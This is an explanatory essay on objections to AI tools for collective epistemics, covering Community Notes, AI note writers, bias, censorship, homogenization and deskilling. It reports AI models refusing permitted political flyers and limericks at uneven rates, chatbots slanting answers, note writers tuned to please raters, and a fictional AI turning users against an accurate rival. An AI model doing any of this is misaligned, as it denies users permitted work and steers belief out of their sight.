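# Objections to using AI to improve collective epistemics

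## What does the AI-for-epistemics agenda propose, and would people use the tools?

AI for epistemics is work to make AI systems better at reaching and conveying the truth, and to build tools that help their users do so. "Epistemics" refers to how people come to believe what they believe, and "collective epistemics" to how a society finds, checks, shares and comes to trust information. The people who promote this work are mostly concerned with advanced AI itself. They expect governments and companies to face many hard decisions about it in a short time, and they want those decisions to rest on accurate beliefs. Much of the writing comes from researchers at or linked to Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society could handle the arrival of very capable AI.

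The programme has drawn several objections. Somebody has to decide what counts as true, and a few AI companies could end up with a lot of authority over what people believe. People might think more alike, or think less well, once machines do their checking for them. Propagandists could use the same techniques, and the research might speed up AI in general. All of these objections depend on people using the tools, which is open to doubt.

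### The agenda

Lukas Finnveden listed many of the agenda's ideas in Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024). That August, he organized them more clearly in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), which divides the work into two parts.

One part of the agenda is technical work to raise AI's skill at tasks like forecasting and policy analysis relative to its other abilities, such as coding or biological research. Finnveden favours a project in which AI systems would write huge numbers of forecasting questions and later look up the outcomes, giving developers practice questions with known answers. Finnveden is wary of a lot of other work that looks useful, because gains from building human know-how into AI systems by hand tend to disappear once developers train models with more computing power (AI researchers call this "the bitter lesson"), and because companies will pay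 for better general-purpose agents anyway. Finnveden therefore argues that the effort should go to problems that neither more computing power nor commercial investment will solve.

The other part is social. It aims to spread AI-produced information and get people to trust it as much as it deserves and no more. Finnveden's examples are mostly institutions and rules. An independent body could measure how truthful the popular AI systems are. A law could forbid paying a developer to make its AI speak well of you. Checkers with different political loyalties could examine the same system, so that most people can find one they believe. Finnveden wrote much less about this part but insisted that it matters just as much.

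Forethought turned the general idea into products in December 2025. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) covers five epistemic tools:

- Community notes for everything would put a short, sourced correction beside misleading content anywhere on the internet. The model is Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter), where volunteers write notes and a note goes on general display only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful.
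- Rhetoric highlighting would flag sentences that persuade by misleading, such as a loaded phrase or a citation that doesn't support the claim. Writers could run it on their own drafts.
- Reliability tracking would score public figures and organisations on their records: did their factual claims match the primary sources, and did their predictions come true?
- Epistemic virtue evals would test AI systems themselves for faults such as flattering the user or favouring the company that made them.
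- Provenance tracing would let a reader follow a claim back through its chain of citations to the original data, with an estimate of how reliable each link is.

Forethought sees no great technical obstacle to early versions, but cost could limit adoption of some tools more than others. Checking one post and writing a note for it would cost between one and ten cents at late-2025 prices, which is trivial if thousands of people read the result. Highlighting rhetoric for a single reader would cost far more. Someone who reads thirty pages an hour, at twenty sentences a page and five model calls a sentence, would use about three million tokens (the word fragments that AI companies bill for) every hour. Forethought put that at a dollar an hour at least, and possibly tens or hundreds of dollars. Prices may fall, but tools that do the work once for many readers are likely to cost less per reader than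 tools that each person runs alone.

### Why its authors think it matters

Finnveden argues that hardly anyone powerful wants AI to take control from humans, so if it happens, it will mostly be because people underestimated the risk. He calls such avoidable mistakes "unforced errors" and says his probability of an AI takeover would more than halve if people held well-calibrated beliefs about the danger. That is one person's estimate, and he treats the danger as mainly a problem of belief. A company might see the risk clearly and press on anyway because it expects a rival to do the same, and better forecasts alone would not help much there. Forethought's wider series, *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), also includes tools for negotiating deals and verifying that the parties keep them. This part of the case probably depends on those as much as on the five tools above.

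Forethought also makes a more ambitious argument, that its tools could shift a whole society towards honesty. It expects most of their benefit to come from this shift, and less from helping individual readers with individual claims. It compares honesty with corruption, where a society can settle into a state in which bribes are rare and scandalous or one in which everyone pays them. In a high-honesty equilibrium, most public statements are honest and people look into suspected lies, so honesty is usually the best policy. In a low-honesty equilibrium, lying is unremarkable, so people benefit from it.

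This argument depends on how audiences respond to exposed lies. Roughly, lying is worthwhile when the gain exceeds the chance of exposure multiplied by the penalty for it. Cheap AI checking raises the chance of exposure, but the penalty depends on an audience that notices and cares, which a tool can't supply by itself. A reader replying to Forethought's 2026 essay on how AI could help or harm epistemics suggested that most of the task may lie in motivating people to care about accuracy at all, because people who feel threatened often speak to show whose side they are on.

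There are also reasons to start early. Reputations take years to build, so an institution that should be trusted in ten years may have to start now. Finnveden adds that nobody yet knows which side AI-based methods will support in many controversies, so people who expect to be proved right may agree now to give those methods weight. Once the answers are known, the losing side will have a strong reason to deny that the methods work. People who reason well are also better at recognising good reasoning tools, so early differences could grow. Finnveden considers these arguments less solid than the argument that AI will have a large influence on belief, and that seems right. People also adapt to new kinds of deception, and distortion provokes opposition, both of which work against the growth of early differences. Forethought grants this but suspects that AI will change the information environment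 faster than people can adapt.

None of these proponents present the work as safe. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) lists as its two biggest worries that powerful tools might steer people away from the truth without anyone noticing, and that a tool that wins trust early might keep it after it stops deserving it. The paper also mentions that whoever has the best tools could turn an information advantage into money or political power, and that people might lose the habit of thinking critically. Critics and proponents therefore worry about much the same dangers, and much of their dispute is over how large each danger is and whether remedies such as open auditing would be enough.

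### Would anyone use the tools?

*Some tools for collective epistemics* (Cotton-Barratt, Lizka and Sourbut, 2026) brought the five sketches to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, in February 2026. In the first objection among the replies, a commenter called mako yass wrote that browser extensions almost never reach a wide public, and that proposals to annotate the whole web always fail because of distribution. Developers have already built such tools many times; Hypothes.is was the last one the commenter had tried.

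mako yass then looked up a counterexample, ad blockers, and found that about 30% of internet users run one, with about half that share on phones. The commenter considered this surprisingly encouraging, but ad blockers are close to a best case because nearly everyone dislikes adverts, the benefit is instant, and the product has had decades of publicity. A tool that tells readers an article they enjoyed is misleading has none of these advantages.

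Crowd-written notes also need many users, whereas an ad blocker works for its first. A note is useful only if other people with the same extension visit the same page, and judging which notes are good takes even more people. Henry Stanley, who was building a Chrome version of the idea, suggested starting with a core group who would annotate a small set of pages, such as the top twenty posts on the technology forum Hacker News. AI could solve part of the problem by writing the first notes, but someone would still have to rate them.

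Forethought anticipated this difficulty, writing of the tools, "Most people won't care enough to proactively seek them out". In a later essay, it predicted that adoption and trust would become a main bottleneck as AI takes over more of the work of building the tools. The proposed responses are to build the tools into platforms or AI assistants that people already use, or to serve experts whose judgement others rely on, so that the public doesn't have to install anything.

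#### Building the tools into a platform

The platform route has been tried on X, which now lets outside developers run AI systems that propose Community Notes, while human raters still decide which notes the public sees. Nathan Young built one of the first of these systems with money from the investor Jaan Tallinn and from the Future of Life Foundation, a nonprofit that incubates new projects. His system wrote the first AI-written note to win approval, as Young reported in *World's First AI Community Note* (2025), and within three weeks people had seen its notes more than 700,000 times.

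AI note-writing grew quickly after that. In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, Purnell (2026) used X's public data to identify 24 AI accounts active between September 2025 and March 2026. They wrote 7.4% of all notes and 13.9% of visible notes. In the first three weeks of May, eight AI contributors accounted for 50.3% of visible notes, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception.

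The largest of these writers belongs to X itself. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the programme, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that X's writer wrote 52% of the displayed notes in June 2026 and that those notes drew 55% of all note views. They also report that the daily number of displayed notes, from humans and AI together, rose 86% between the start of September 2025, just before AI writers arrived, and September 2026. Together, these figures suggest that nearly all the growth came from AI. If X's writer kept its June share into September, everyone else combined was producing about a tenth fewer displayed notes than before. Still, Miller and colleagues found that 42% of the posts with a displayed note had no human proposal, so AI writers do seem to reach posts that volunteers leave alone.

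This is good evidence against the claim that nobody would use such tools. Readers saw the notes without installing anything. Notes also seem to change behaviour. Earlier research that Miller and colleagues cite found that reposts fall by 46% once a post carries a note.

It is much weaker evidence for "everything". X had spent more than four years building up a crowd of raters before the first AI writer joined, and most websites have no such crowd. Even on X the coverage is thin. Indicator counted nearly 61,000 helpful notes since AI contributors joined, or roughly two hundred a day. The widest feed that X offers to AI writers, which includes any post that at least one user has shown some sign of doubting, holds about 24,000 posts a day. Many of those posts need no correction, but someone lying on X would still have little reason to fear being corrected.

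Notes are delayed mainly by a shortage of human attention to rate them. Purnell found that the vast majority never collect enough ratings for a verdict, and that AI notes which did get one waited a median of 6.0 hours, against 6.3 for human notes. Forethought had hoped that AI would deliver context before a false claim goes viral, but over those seven months faster writing saved almost no time because people still had to rate the notes. X's own AI writer has since come to need fewer ratings per displayed note. In June it produced 52% of displayed notes using 22% of all ratings. Forethought's sketch would go further and let an AI predict how readers will rate a note, so that the note can appear before they rate it.

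#### Assistants and experts

In the forum thread, the user dschwarz proposed bundling the tools into AI assistants, for instance as a plugin for Anthropic's Claude, but admitted that plugin registries leave most of the distribution problem unsolved. People clearly will ask an assistant to check things when asking is easy. On X, a user can tag a chatbot under a post and get a public answer in seconds. *Fact-check?* (Renault and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025, or more than six thousand a day. Some users only wanted to mock the poster, but most seem to have had real doubts.

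These are general chatbots, so their popularity does not show that people would choose a tool designed with more care. Another study that *Fact-check?* summarises covered 169,137 exchanges with Grok and found that the answers often reach only small audiences. This is a problem for the honesty argument, because an answer that few people see may well help the person who asked but does little to discourage lying.

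Tools built for experts don't need mass appeal. Forethought compares them to weather satellites, which improve everyone's forecasts even though almost nobody looks at the data directly. Likely first users include journalists, peer reviewers, legislative staff and finance firms that trade on what companies say. Human forecasting is a discouraging precedent, because it has useful methods but has never really caught on among professionals. Finnveden doubts that the precedent carries over, and guesses that AI forecasting will be adopted more easily. The argument is that professions are slow to change their habits, but people already expect to score AI systems numerically, and ignoring AI forecasts will be a serious disadvantage once they are plainly better than the experts'. This is plausible for questions that resolve within months, but less so for the long-range questions that matter most to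 the agenda, where a track record takes years to build.

The most direct attempt to build new tools has been the Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, which paid participants $25,000 to $50,000 to develop pilot projects over twelve weeks in the summer and autumn of 2025. Several of those projects have continued, some with the foundation's support, according to a reply in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter. The reply includes no user numbers, and continued funding from the foundation does not show that people want to use the tools.

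The same discussion turned to whether people would trust the underlying models not to be subtly biased. The reply was that this trust matters, that "we'll partly find out as we go", and that epistemic virtue evals would help. A reader objected that even if the tools were perfectly fair, half of their intended users might see a left-wing bias and the other half a right-wing one. The reader proposed a purpose-built model whose training data anyone could inspect.

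## Who would decide what counts as true?

Letting people inspect a model's training data would settle only part of the argument about bias. For any tool that corrects people, someone still has to decide what to check, which sources to believe and when to warn.

### One claim, many decisions

Suppose a politician posts on X that crime has doubled since the mayor took office. An AI can write a note on the post only after a user has requested one, and X considers whether that user's earlier requests led to successful notes. X's own AI writer predicts whether raters would approve a note on the post, and drops most posts where approval seems unlikely. Miller and colleagues report that this filter let through 17% of the 682,889 posts in the widest feed over four weeks of June 2026. It also discarded about a quarter of the posts in that feed on which a volunteer's note succeeded. Raters will probably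 split on a claim about crime, so the filter seems more likely to discard it than a mislabelled photograph.

Somebody also has to choose which evidence to use, since sources such as police records and victim surveys can conflict. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) describes an AI writer that the two built at MIT and ran on X for three months. It cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, compared with 1.6% for volunteers writing about the same posts, while the volunteers cited other posts on X far more often. The AI's sources scored somewhat better on an outside website's ratings of news outlets, though those ratings are also judgements.

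Someone also has to interpret a claim's wording. A claim that crime "doubled" could refer to all crime or only murder, and someone must decide whether it is false if the true rise was 80%. Reading posts too literally was a clear weakness of Li and Bakker's AI note writer. Raters with reservations about a note could give their reasons, and they marked AI notes as unnecessary 36.6% of the time, compared with 25.7% for human notes on the same posts. Often the AI had corrected a joke or an opinion as if it were a factual claim.

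A reliability score, another of Forethought's proposed tools, adds up many such decisions. Say the politician has made 100 statements, of which 60 are true, 10 are false and 30 are too vague to settle. Leaving out the vague ones gives 86%, and counting them as failures gives 60%. If readers see a warning whenever a score is below 75%, the rule for vague statements determines whether this politician gets one, even if everybody agrees about every fact.

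### The censorship objection

A warning label can suppress speech without deleting any of it. Besides the fall in reposts described earlier, Miller and colleagues cite research in which notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post. Proponents see those figures as success, but a critic can read them as a measure of the label's power, and a wrong label might be just as powerful. A reliability score could go further, because it would apply to a speaker across subjects. People might learn to avoid any topic on which the checkers are likely to object.

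On this view, a government that dislikes a claim could pressure the company that chooses the sources or sets the threshold instead of banning it, and users would see only a neutral-looking note. An owner with political interests could change the sources or the threshold without outside pressure.

The usual reply is that a note adds speech. The original post stays up, readers can ignore the note, and anyone who thinks it's wrong can say so. That's a good answer to the charge that labelling is by definition censorship, but it doesn't address the worry about control. If one party can determine what the notes say across a whole platform, the freedom to disagree with them matters much less.

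### Bridging

Community Notes was an attempt to build a system in which no one party has that control. Baxter, Coleman and colleagues recall in *The Making of Community Notes* that platforms in 2019 relied on their own staff or professional media organisations to judge claims, and that many people wanted neither. Their first pilot required a plain supermajority of 84% of raters to find a note helpful. They later replaced this with the current test, known as bridging, which requires agreement between raters who usually disagree.

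Raters mark a note as not helpful, somewhat helpful or helpful, which count as 0, 0.5 and 1. As the explainer *Community Notes by X* sets out, the algorithm then tries to account for every rating as a sum of four terms:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm estimates viewpoints from patterns in past ratings, without data on who is on the left or the right, although Li and Bakker note that the result lines up closely with political ideology. The last term is large when a note appeals to people who share its viewpoint, so it accounts for partisan support. The helpfulness term captures the remaining support and determines whether the public sees the note. X's public documentation has long listed the main threshold as 0.40. In practice a note also needs about ten ratings, because the algorithm pulls the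 helpfulness score towards zero when there are few.

A simplified example shows the difference from voting. In it, 80% of raters belong to side A, at +1 on the viewpoint scale, and 20% belong to side B, at −1. All raters are equally lenient.

| | Side A finds it helpful | Side B finds it helpful | Share of all raters | Mean plus helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.50 |
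| Note 2 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.70 |

Note 1 wins a vote by 74% to 70%. The bridging model picks note 2 instead, because both sides rate it 0.70, while note 1's ratings are 0.50 plus or minus 0.40 depending on viewpoint (0.90 from side A and 0.10 from side B). The old 84% rule would have rejected both notes. But if side A grew from 80% to 95% of raters, note 1 would reach 86% and pass under that rule, even though side B opposed it as strongly as before.

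The answer depends on where the scale's zero is. If the algorithm put zero at the average rater, well inside side A, note 1 would score 0.74 and win after all. X's design counters this by penalising large helpfulness terms, so the algorithm tends to attribute lopsided support to raters' viewpoints instead. So even bridging depends on technical choices that somebody at X made, though outsiders can inspect them.

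#### What bridging can't do

Two political camps can agree on something false, but Baxter argues that agreement and truth go together in practice, since people who disagree about most things tend to agree only on notes that are very accurate. A study that Miller and colleagues cite offers some support, finding that 97% of the notes it examined about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. Vaccines have plenty of authoritative sources, though, so notes on other subjects may be less accurate.

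Requiring agreement also gives each side something like a veto. If only 10% of side B approved of note 2, the note's figure would fall from 0.70 to 0.40, below that of note 1. Coleman defends the requirement by arguing that a correct note has little point if it won't inform people, and could reduce trust in the system. That's a sensible policy for a product, but it means that a false claim one side is determined to believe may carry no note, and readers can't tell it apart from a claim that nobody found fault with.

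Many other notes stay hidden because too few people rate them. But even among human-written notes that had received ten ratings or an earlier verdict, only about one in ten became public, according to Miller and colleagues.

AI writers raise a newer problem, because they can learn what raters like. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* proposed in 2025 that AI be allowed to write notes. Only people would rate them, but their ratings would be used to improve the AI. X has since adopted this approach. Its AI writer includes a version of the company's Grok model trained on what people previously found helpful, and a second trained model rejects drafts that raters would probably dislike. After a note is published, another program checks its ratings every minute and may withdraw it after as few as three ratings.

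Li and Bakker's trial is the best outside evidence on how well such notes perform. They compared 1,614 AI notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings. On a scale from 0 to 100, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about ten points higher. Right-leaning raters scored them only about one point higher, so the claim that AI notes do better across the political spectrum is true, but only narrowly for raters on the right. The public saw a smaller share of the AI notes (13%, against 18% of the human notes), at least partly because X's rules made the AI wait until users had flagged a post. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

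Raters praised the AI's sources and neutral language. But when they had reservations, they marked AI notes as incorrect about as often as human ones (24.0% of the time against 22.6%, a difference that could easily be chance), so the notes they liked better were not obviously more accurate. Li and Bakker measured opinions of notes without independently checking the facts, and their AI writer, unlike X's, was not trained on ratings. It is still unclear whether such training makes notes more accurate or only more agreeable. If it only makes them more agreeable, that would be a case of the undetected steering that Forethought worries about and calls epistemic misalignment.

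### Providers already shape answers

Most AI answers reach people without a crowd of raters reviewing them first. Two tests from 2026 show how much the provider matters, although both examined general models rather than epistemic tools.

The larger one is the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. It asked each model seven questions about leaders and institutions in ten places, repeated every question five times, and collected 13,524 responses. Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively punish criticism of the authorities, and five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) do not. All the requests were in English and came from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply.

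When the Board asked for a critical protest flyer or limerick, the models refused, on average, 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% of requests about the restrictive ones. Grok 4 Fast never refused, and GPT-5.2 refused at almost the same rate for both groups (23% and 24%). The gap was larger for Gemini 3 Pro (1% for permissive places and 30% for restrictive ones) and Claude Sonnet 4 (16% and 59%). Some models also cited a general policy against criticising world leaders, but produced the flyer when the leader was Donald Trump or King Charles.

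The Board could not determine why the models refused more often for some countries than for others. The models may have absorbed foreign censorship laws, which some refusals cited. But Taiwan, which has strong protections for speech, had the fifth-highest refusal rate, which suggests that the models may react to politically sensitive subjects more generally. The Board also found no difference between the two groups of countries in how often models refused to give a political opinion. Although refusing to write a flyer is not a false statement about the world, the refusals matter here because a checking tool built on such a model might decline to answer questions about some governments more than others, and its users would have no easy way to find out.

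Government influence could also enter through the training data. *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, describes a study in Nature in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. ChatGPT answered in English that China is not generally considered one, and in Chinese that it depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots.

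The other test looked at political slant. In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six chatbots political questions and sorted the answers by whether they gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43%, and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time, so a provider can evidently build a model that does this. But as The Decoder points out, some of the right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus, and giving both sides equal room on those questions could mislead.

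Owners don't seem to fully control their chatbots' political slant. The social network Gab says it built its chatbot Arya on conservative principles, but Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, which matches Elon Musk's own. The Decoder takes this match as a sign of deliberate intervention, which is plausible but not proven by a single topic.

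### Governments and neutrality

The US government has already tried to set rules on truthfulness and ideological bias for the language models its agencies buy. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. That December the Office of Management and Budget followed with guidance for agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Under the guidance, models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete, and they must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas".

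Almost anyone could accept those principles, including supporters of AI for epistemics. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a dogma, and the government makes that decision while also being the customer. An agency can end a contract if a supplier refuses to correct a violation. By May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) had issued instructions for applying the principles to its own purchasing.

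The guidance is milder than the order's title suggests. It mostly requires suppliers to hand over documents about how they built and tested a model. It exempts national security systems and lapses after two years unless OMB renews it. It also covers only what the government buys. Companies might still change their public models to suit a large customer, but most of the models still leaned left in the Washington Post test, nearly a year after the order.

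A proposal from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, would reach much further. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a policy under which a company could be deceiving consumers if it distorts its AI's answers for undisclosed ideological ends. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes one of the FTC's examples, a developer who secretly trains a model to correct for what the developer believes are "historical injustices" in the facts. A company could avoid liability by disclosing its model's aims prominently enough to change what users expect.

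The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object that "the government may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". The International Center for Law & Economics warned that the FTC's concern with ideological distortion could extend to speech with the strongest constitutional protection.

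This is close to what the censorship objection predicts. The FTC's rule would punish secrecy rather than error, which is its most defensible feature, and supporters of epistemic tools also want disclosure. But the agency would still have to decide which undisclosed choices are distortions and which are ordinary editing. A company that runs a checking tool would know that the officials making those decisions answer to a president whose statements the tool may have to correct.

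### Authority in a few hands

A handful of companies now provide AI to more than a billion people. When a newspaper slants its coverage, readers of other newspapers can notice, but a change to a widely used model reaches all its users at once, as well as people using other companies' products built on it. The Oversight Board warns that those companies may find it hard to override restrictions in the underlying model.

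Authority is currently spread across providers, whose models gave noticeably different results for the same request in these tests. Control over specialised tools may turn out to be more concentrated. For example, X runs the platform, designs the scoring algorithm and operates the AI that writes about half of the displayed notes. Miller and colleagues answer that X's AI writer uses the same public interface as its competitors and that human raters have the final say. Both points limit X's power, but the company still sets the rules for everyone else.

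Concentration could also last after the reasons for it have gone. In what Forethought calls trust lock-in, people adopt a tool because they trust it, and its wide adoption makes others trust it more. The tool may then recommend itself and criticize its rivals. Even without dishonesty, a mediocre tool that arrived early could keep its position in the same way. Forethought considers this the central danger for tools that track misinformation, but still wants careful people to build them early, because some tool will get the advantage of being first anyway. This argument has some merit, but untrustworthy builders can make it too, so it works only if outsiders can tell which builders are careful.

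#### Audits and rival checkers

Forethought's main remedy is openness, with records that let outsiders inspect how a tool works and test how it behaves. Community Notes shows that this can work. X publishes the scoring code and the ratings, so Li and Bakker could recalculate scores themselves. But Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Community Notes* that although Meta, TikTok and YouTube all say they based their versions on X's algorithm, none has opened its code or data.

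Openness has limits even where companies accept it. An audit can establish that a system followed its rules, but people may still object to the rules. Language models are also harder to audit than a scoring formula, because the reasons they give don't reliably explain their answers. The Oversight Board found that models cited policies they didn't apply consistently. Auditors will probably learn more by running the same test across many subjects and political targets, as the Board did, than by reading the models' explanations.

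Lukas Finnveden's proposal for checkers with different political loyalties should increase trust in the answers to questions such as whether a photograph is old. On more contested questions, the checkers may only report that they disagree. That would be honest and useful, but the tool's maker would still have to decide what users see.

#### Letting users choose

The most direct way to avoid a single arbiter is to let people pick their own sources. One reader's tool might rely on official statistics and another's on a favourite newspaper. This would weaken the censorship objection and the worry that everyone will come to think alike. But it could also let people shut out any source that might correct them.

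*A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In* (Gooen, 2025), which Gooen labels speculative fiction, describes a 2028 in which each political camp has its own reasoning AI. Evaluations show that a less popular system is the most accurate, but hardly anyone cares, and one camp's AI becomes skilled at making its users distrust that system. The AIs bet against each other, and at first the accurate one wins money. Its rivals then adopt its views on precise, near-term facts, where they would otherwise keep losing, and disagree with it instead on claims that are hard to test. After a race to win over the undecided, most people stay with one AI for good.

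In the story, even hostile camps have a reason to get checkable facts right when mistakes cost them money, much as raters who disagree about politics can agree that a video is two years old. The camps diverge on questions where nothing forces a correction. Arya's results suggest that building an AI that reliably takes one side has so far been harder than Gooen assumes, though Grok's answer on trans rights suggests that it may be possible one topic at a time. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* found that chatbots from conservative social media sites were already dividing the market and that their performance was uneven.

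A tool could let users choose their sources and still show how accurate each source has been on questions with known answers. In Gooen's scenario, people ignore that information, so publishing scores would not be enough. The scores would have to appear where people already look, and somebody would have to decide which questions to score.

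## Would relying on these tools make people think alike, or think less well?

The homogenization objection is that a choice of tools adds variety only if the tools make different mistakes. If most of them run on similar models, people who pick different ones may still get the same wrong answer, and a group can be worse off for this even when each member becomes more accurate. A separate worry, deskilling, is that people may lose the ability to check claims, or never gain it, because a tool does the checking. That harms them first, and later everyone who relied on them to catch errors.

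Both worries appear in *AI Epistemic Risks*, a June 2026 review by Yang, Casper and colleagues. It describes three ways AI could damage a society's thinking: persuasion and manipulation; cognitive offloading (handing mental work to a machine); and feedback loops, in which people and AI systems draw on each other's output until the range of ideas narrows. The review also argues that AI could do more than any earlier technology to improve how people form beliefs, but that this won't happen by default.

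### Correlated errors

Suppose n people each estimate next year's inflation rate, and a central bank acts on the average. If each person's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two people have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

σ²(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ)

Averaging people's estimates cancels the errors peculiar to each person but leaves the errors they share. In a large group, the variance of the average's error is roughly σ²ρ, where σ² is the variance of each person's error and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors.

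| 1,000 people who ... | σ² | ρ | Variance of their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| judge independently | 1 | 0 | 0.001 |
| already share many sources | 1 | 0.4 | about 0.40 |
| all use the same AI | 0.5 | 0.3 | about 0.15 |

The AI halves each person's error variance, so each individual is more accurate. But the variance of the group's average becomes 150 times larger if these people used to judge independently, and falls by more than half if they already shared many sources. It stays the same if the original correlation between their errors was about 0.15.

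The objection therefore depends on how independently people formed their views before they used the AI. On most public questions they probably weren't very independent, since they read the same news agencies and follow people they agree with. The AI might also add to the old shared errors instead of replacing them, especially if it learned from the same sources. In that case ρ could rise well above 0.3, and if it passed 0.8, even the people in the second row would do worse with the AI.

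The formula leaves out the value of unusual ideas. If one researcher in a hundred pursues an unpopular theory that turns out to be right, that researcher may contribute a lot to the field, even though their opinion barely changed the average.

### How alike are the models and their users?

The best-known evidence on whether different models give similar answers comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. The average similarity in meaning between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies on different continents, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" to advertise a phone case.

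Those scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar such answers would be anyway. Jiang and colleagues report that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but acknowledge that the comparison isn't matched, because two descriptions of a phone case will naturally resemble each other. A reanalysis, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026), examined pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs still scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers.

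Unlike those two studies, *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared models with people. It covered 23 models and 13 languages, and found that the models' texts were more alike than human texts in every language. It also found that switching models helps somewhat, since answers from different models had a similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.857 for answers from the same model.

So models seem to be more uniform than people, at least in open-ended writing. But epistemic tools mostly deal with factual questions, on which models may agree because they are all correct. The formula depends on whether models are wrong on the same questions, which none of these studies measured.

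There is less evidence about users. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), 4,088 Americans each discussed questions from earlier public deliberations with one of six models. Their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on a 0-to-10 scale for one set of questions and 1.30 for another. Some of that movement is probably people answering slightly differently the second time. The six models didn't differ significantly in their effect on beliefs, which suggests switching providers might not have added much variety. But the size of the shifts doesn't show whether people's answers became more alike, since everyone could move by a point without getting closer together.

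*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) measured how far each person's values were from their group's average. Among its 188 participants, this distance fell by 7.6% to 22.4% in the groups that talked to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, and rose by 11.5% in the comparison group. The difference from the comparison group was statistically significant for ChatGPT and Gemini, and narrowly missed significance for Claude. It appeared only in the study's third phase, not its second. People became more alike in how strongly they held their values, but not in how they ranked them.

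*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) reports similar evidence from a small experiment on how opinions spread through networks. The human-only network ended with the most diverse opinions, but the experiment ran the human-only and mixed networks only once each, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, explain how such convergence might happen. In belief offloading, a person adopts a belief because of an AI's output, acts on it, and keeps reasoning from it. This differs from ordinary cognitive offloading, such as saving a phone number, which doesn't commit anyone to a view. In their example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, goes to the upmarket chain Waitrose on its advice, and gradually comes to identify with the people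 who shop there. Since most users rely on the same few models, an update to one could push many people's beliefs in the same direction.

This argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, and much of the definition would also fit someone who picks up opinions from a newspaper. Guingrich and colleagues reply that an AI composes a view instead of passing on somebody else's, but columnists also compose their own views. The number of people who share one model is probably the more important difference.

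### What happens to skills

Deskilling is easier to test, because researchers can take the AI away and see what people can still do. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to complete tasks in an unfamiliar Python library with or without an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic's summary, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI group didn't finish the tasks significantly faster.

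The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the part of the quiz most like checking a claim. Programmers without AI had run into and fixed more errors, which probably taught them something. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Four participants who let it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so better learners may just have been more likely to ask conceptual questions.

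Larger trials give mixed results (Fan 2026, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*). Bastani and colleagues had about a thousand high-school students practise maths with a GPT-4 tutor, with a version that gave hints instead of solutions, or without AI. The ordinary tutor raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. The hint version raised practice scores by 127% and did no detectable harm to exam scores. In trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 people, AI help reduced later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who had asked for solutions.

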